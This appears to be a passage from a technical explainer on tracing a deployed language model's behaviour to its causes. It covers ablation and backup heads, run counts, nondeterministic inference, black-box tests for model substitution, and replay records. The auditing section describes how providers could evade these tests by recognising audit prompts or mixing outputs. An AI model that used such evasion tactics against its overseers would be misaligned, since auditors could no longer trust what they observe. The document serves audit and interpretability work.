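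When several off states are possible, ideas about what is normal can help choose between them. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that equations alone can't determine what caused what, and adds a theory of defaults. A shop normally has a current policy page, so someone judging whether the outdated page was a mistake should compare it with today's page, not an empty slot.

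Even with a well-chosen off state, removing an intervention shows its effect only when everything else is set as it was in the test. For example, switching off an adapter may change nothing under the test prompt because the behaviour it taught appears only under a different prompt.

### Networks that compensate

If an investigator switches off something smaller, such as an attention head or a few layers of an adapter, the rest of the network can make up for the loss. Researchers named this the Hydra effect in 2023.

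*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how GPT-2 small, an early language model, compensates when parts of it are removed. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name. The logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

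Tests on the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. They therefore remove each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them gone, and measure how much its effect grows. The change is exactly the sum of all the interactions between that head and the removed ones. This method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not just responding to a damaged model.

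Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything wakes up. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from those neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value for the opposite verdict. Within that range, the contribution of another component r followed a straight line:

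E(λ) = own + γλ.

If the slope γ is negative, the component always opposes the main signal, so its contribution rises when the signal is removed. With own = 1 and γ = −1, for example, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the dose is 0. It would look like a dormant backup, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

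The evidence for a single explanation is strong in these tasks, but Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that a backup response grew and suppression faded as researchers removed ten heads in turn from one small model. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the backup response, so the response probably depends on indirect routes too.

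The size of an ablation effect depends on the method. Researchers may replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt, and each replacement changes the model by a different amount. They should therefore test several strengths of intervention. They should also remove the component together with any others suspected of compensating for its loss. For an unmerged adapter, they can vary the strength by lowering its scaling factor, α.

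Compensation can bias a ranking of an adapter's parts, as in Chen, Dong and Zhang's experiment on adapter layers. It doesn't bias the test that switches off the whole adapter, because the difference between the adapted model and the original is the adapter's total effect.

Removing a trait is harder still, because the deletion can change other traits too. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for prompts that did and did not elicit a behaviour, found the main directions in which they differed, and deleted those directions while the model ran. In six models, deleting the directions for one kind of refusal often changed other kinds about as much. Removing behaviour A could also change behaviour B substantially while removing B hardly affected A. If forbidden promises stop after someone deletes a "sycophancy"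 direction, the deletion may have worked by changing something other than sycophancy.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the page raises the rate of forbidden promises from 1% to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs in each configuration is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

which comes to about 2,300. With only 200 runs each, the shop would expect four promises with the page and two without it, and the configuration without the page would show none at all 13% of the time. Doubling a rate from 10% to 20% is much easier to detect, at about 200 runs each.

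Clean runs also do not rule out forbidden promises. If none appear in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs are still consistent with a rate of 1%.

Interactions take about four times as many runs to measure as main effects of the same size. Suppose a single result has variance σ², and N runs are split equally among the four combinations of two interventions. A main effect compares one half of the runs with the other, so its estimate has variance 2σ²/(N/2), or 4σ²/N. An interaction adds and subtracts the averages of four quarters, so its estimate has variance 4σ²/(N/4), or 16σ²/N. If a main effect of one percentage point takes 4,600 runs, an interaction of one point at similar rates takes about 18,500, and an interaction of half a point takes about 74,000.

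The shop can reduce these numbers. A factorial design uses every run to estimate every main effect, which let Järviniemi and colleagues study 12 features at once. Asking the same questions in every configuration removes the variation between questions. Scoring a recorded reply gives its probability without sampling. Testing on questions where the promise is common also helps, but the analysis may be circular if the shop chose those questions because of their results. However, sampling more replies doesn't average out the random variation between training runs, so comparing two kinds of adapter requires training several of each.

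More runs let the shop estimate more precisely how much the prompt line changes the probability of a promise, but attributing one customer's promise to that line still requires a convention about the random draws used to sample the reply.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Hosted models often answer the same request differently, even at temperature zero. The temperature is the number a sampler divides the logits by, and when it is set to zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token.

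Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and its code may add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. In a 2025 post, Thinking Machines argued that this is the main reason results vary, rather than the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish, which many engineers had blamed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Batch size varies with the load on the server. Thinking Machines added, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that servers without graphics processors have the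 same problem.

These tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the replies may have little in common after that. If the shop deletes the outdated page, reruns the question once at temperature zero and gets a different answer, the cause could be a busier server. The shop should first rerun the unchanged configuration several times.

Even a request that runs alone on the server may not get the same answer each time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request by itself and studied the effect of caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work on the beginning of a text. Caching changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the rounding. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

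Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code to be batch-invariant, meaning that batch size no longer affects the result. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its version, which also accepts a random seed with each request so that users can reproduce a reply sampled at a temperature above zero. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, and its throughput is 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant serving.

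Repeatable inference is still slow enough to discourage everyday use. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch onto slower code and cut throughput by 56%. But an investigator needs repeatability only for the replays, which can run on a separate server.

### Seeing only the outputs

A customer or outside auditor usually can't remove anything. They can collect replies and test whether the distribution has changed.

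Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples from a reference model P with samples from a service Q. For two replies y and y′ to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test estimates

E[k(y, y′) | both from P] + E[k(y, y′) | both from Q] − 2E[k(y, y′) | one from each].

The measure is zero if the two sources have the same distribution of replies. If the distributions differ, replies from the same source usually agree more than replies from different ones. To judge whether a result could be chance, the auditor shuffles the source labels on the replies many times and recalculates the measure each time. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Llama models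 and found that 11 had a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had released.

A test can detect that a model has changed without identifying the change. Gao and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and asked it to continue Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, the test still detected the tuning more than half the time, but an auditor who saw only the continuations would have no reason to suspect that the model had been tuned on code.

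Later methods detect much smaller changes at much lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" as the prompt and compare the average log-probabilities of the next token, which can detect one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Adapters are harder to detect, because one step of LoRA moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full tuning.

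Monitoring 189 services for more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software.

Most services don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output, and uses inputs for which the top two tokens are nearly tied. If the two tokens' logits differ by d and the temperature is τ, the model picks the leading token over the other with probability σ(d/τ). This is 50% at an exact tie, but if the model changes so that d becomes 0.01, it rises to more than 99.99% at τ = 0.001. Inputs that produce a tie are therefore very sensitive to changes in the model. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. A provider's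 public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a larger one.

A new prompt could equally well set off such an alarm. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X. They also mention infrastructure bugs that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Both kinds of problem can change the replies without changing the weights.

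A test designed to be unaffected by some changes can help narrow down what changed. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its factual knowledge, which should stay the same under a new system prompt, new sampling settings or new serving software. In its tests, it detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. If a sensitive test detects a change but KBF doesn't, the provider probably hasn't swapped the model, though it could still have changed a prompt, a small adapter or a server setting. When an agent's actions matter more than its wording, *AgentProv* (2026) is useful because it compares the agent's choices of tools, using a method similar to Gao and colleagues' test.

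A dishonest provider can defeat many of these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual audit questions and send them to the model it claims to be using. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider could also mix outputs from the real and substitute models to make the substitution harder to detect.

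An auditor can run stricter checks if the deployer cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's tokens, rather than its output distribution, with those a trusted reference model produces from the same random seed. This can confirm that the service ran the configuration it claimed. To learn which part of that configuration caused a reply, the auditor still needs someone with access to change the parts one at a time. A reasonable arrangement would be for the auditor to choose the ablations and the deployer to run them.

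### Records for a later replay

Even a deployer with full access can't test a configuration it no longer has. The shop should save the following for each reply, or save each version once and note which one was in use for each reply.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every token the model read, including default prompts and template text | Removing the real prompt and not a reconstruction of it |
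| The retrieved passages themselves, with dates | Restoring a page that someone has since corrected |
| The exact model version, and the adapter unmerged with its α | Switching the adapter off and on |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and the random seed or generator state | Repeating the draws |
| Serving software, hardware, numerical precision, batch mode and cache state | Ruling out changes unrelated to the interventions |
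| The reply's tokens and their log-probabilities | Checking that a replay matches the original |
| Tuning data in order, the prompts used with it, training settings and earlier checkpoints | Retraining without a stage or a set of examples |
| A dated log of every change | Separating changes that overlapped |

Before removing anything, the investigator should feed the recorded reply through the restored configuration and compare the token log-probabilities with the saved ones. Small differences probably come from rounding. A large difference at one token suggests something is missing from the record, such as a line of the prompt or a sampling rule. This check works even if the original server was not deterministic, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the reply.

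For a conversation or an agent, the record has to cover every turn and tool result. Because a model's earlier actions make similar later ones more likely, the replay may need to start long before the reply that drew the complaint.

A shop that rents its model can't keep the weights. It can ask for a fixed version, but that may not prevent changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The shop can send the model a fixed set of questions every day and save the answers. If the model starts making forbidden promises in March, the shop can then check whether its other answers changed at the same time.

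The training records are the hardest to recover later, so the shop should ask for the old chats, the tuning prompt and the unmerged adapter when it accepts the contractor's work, while the contractor still has them.
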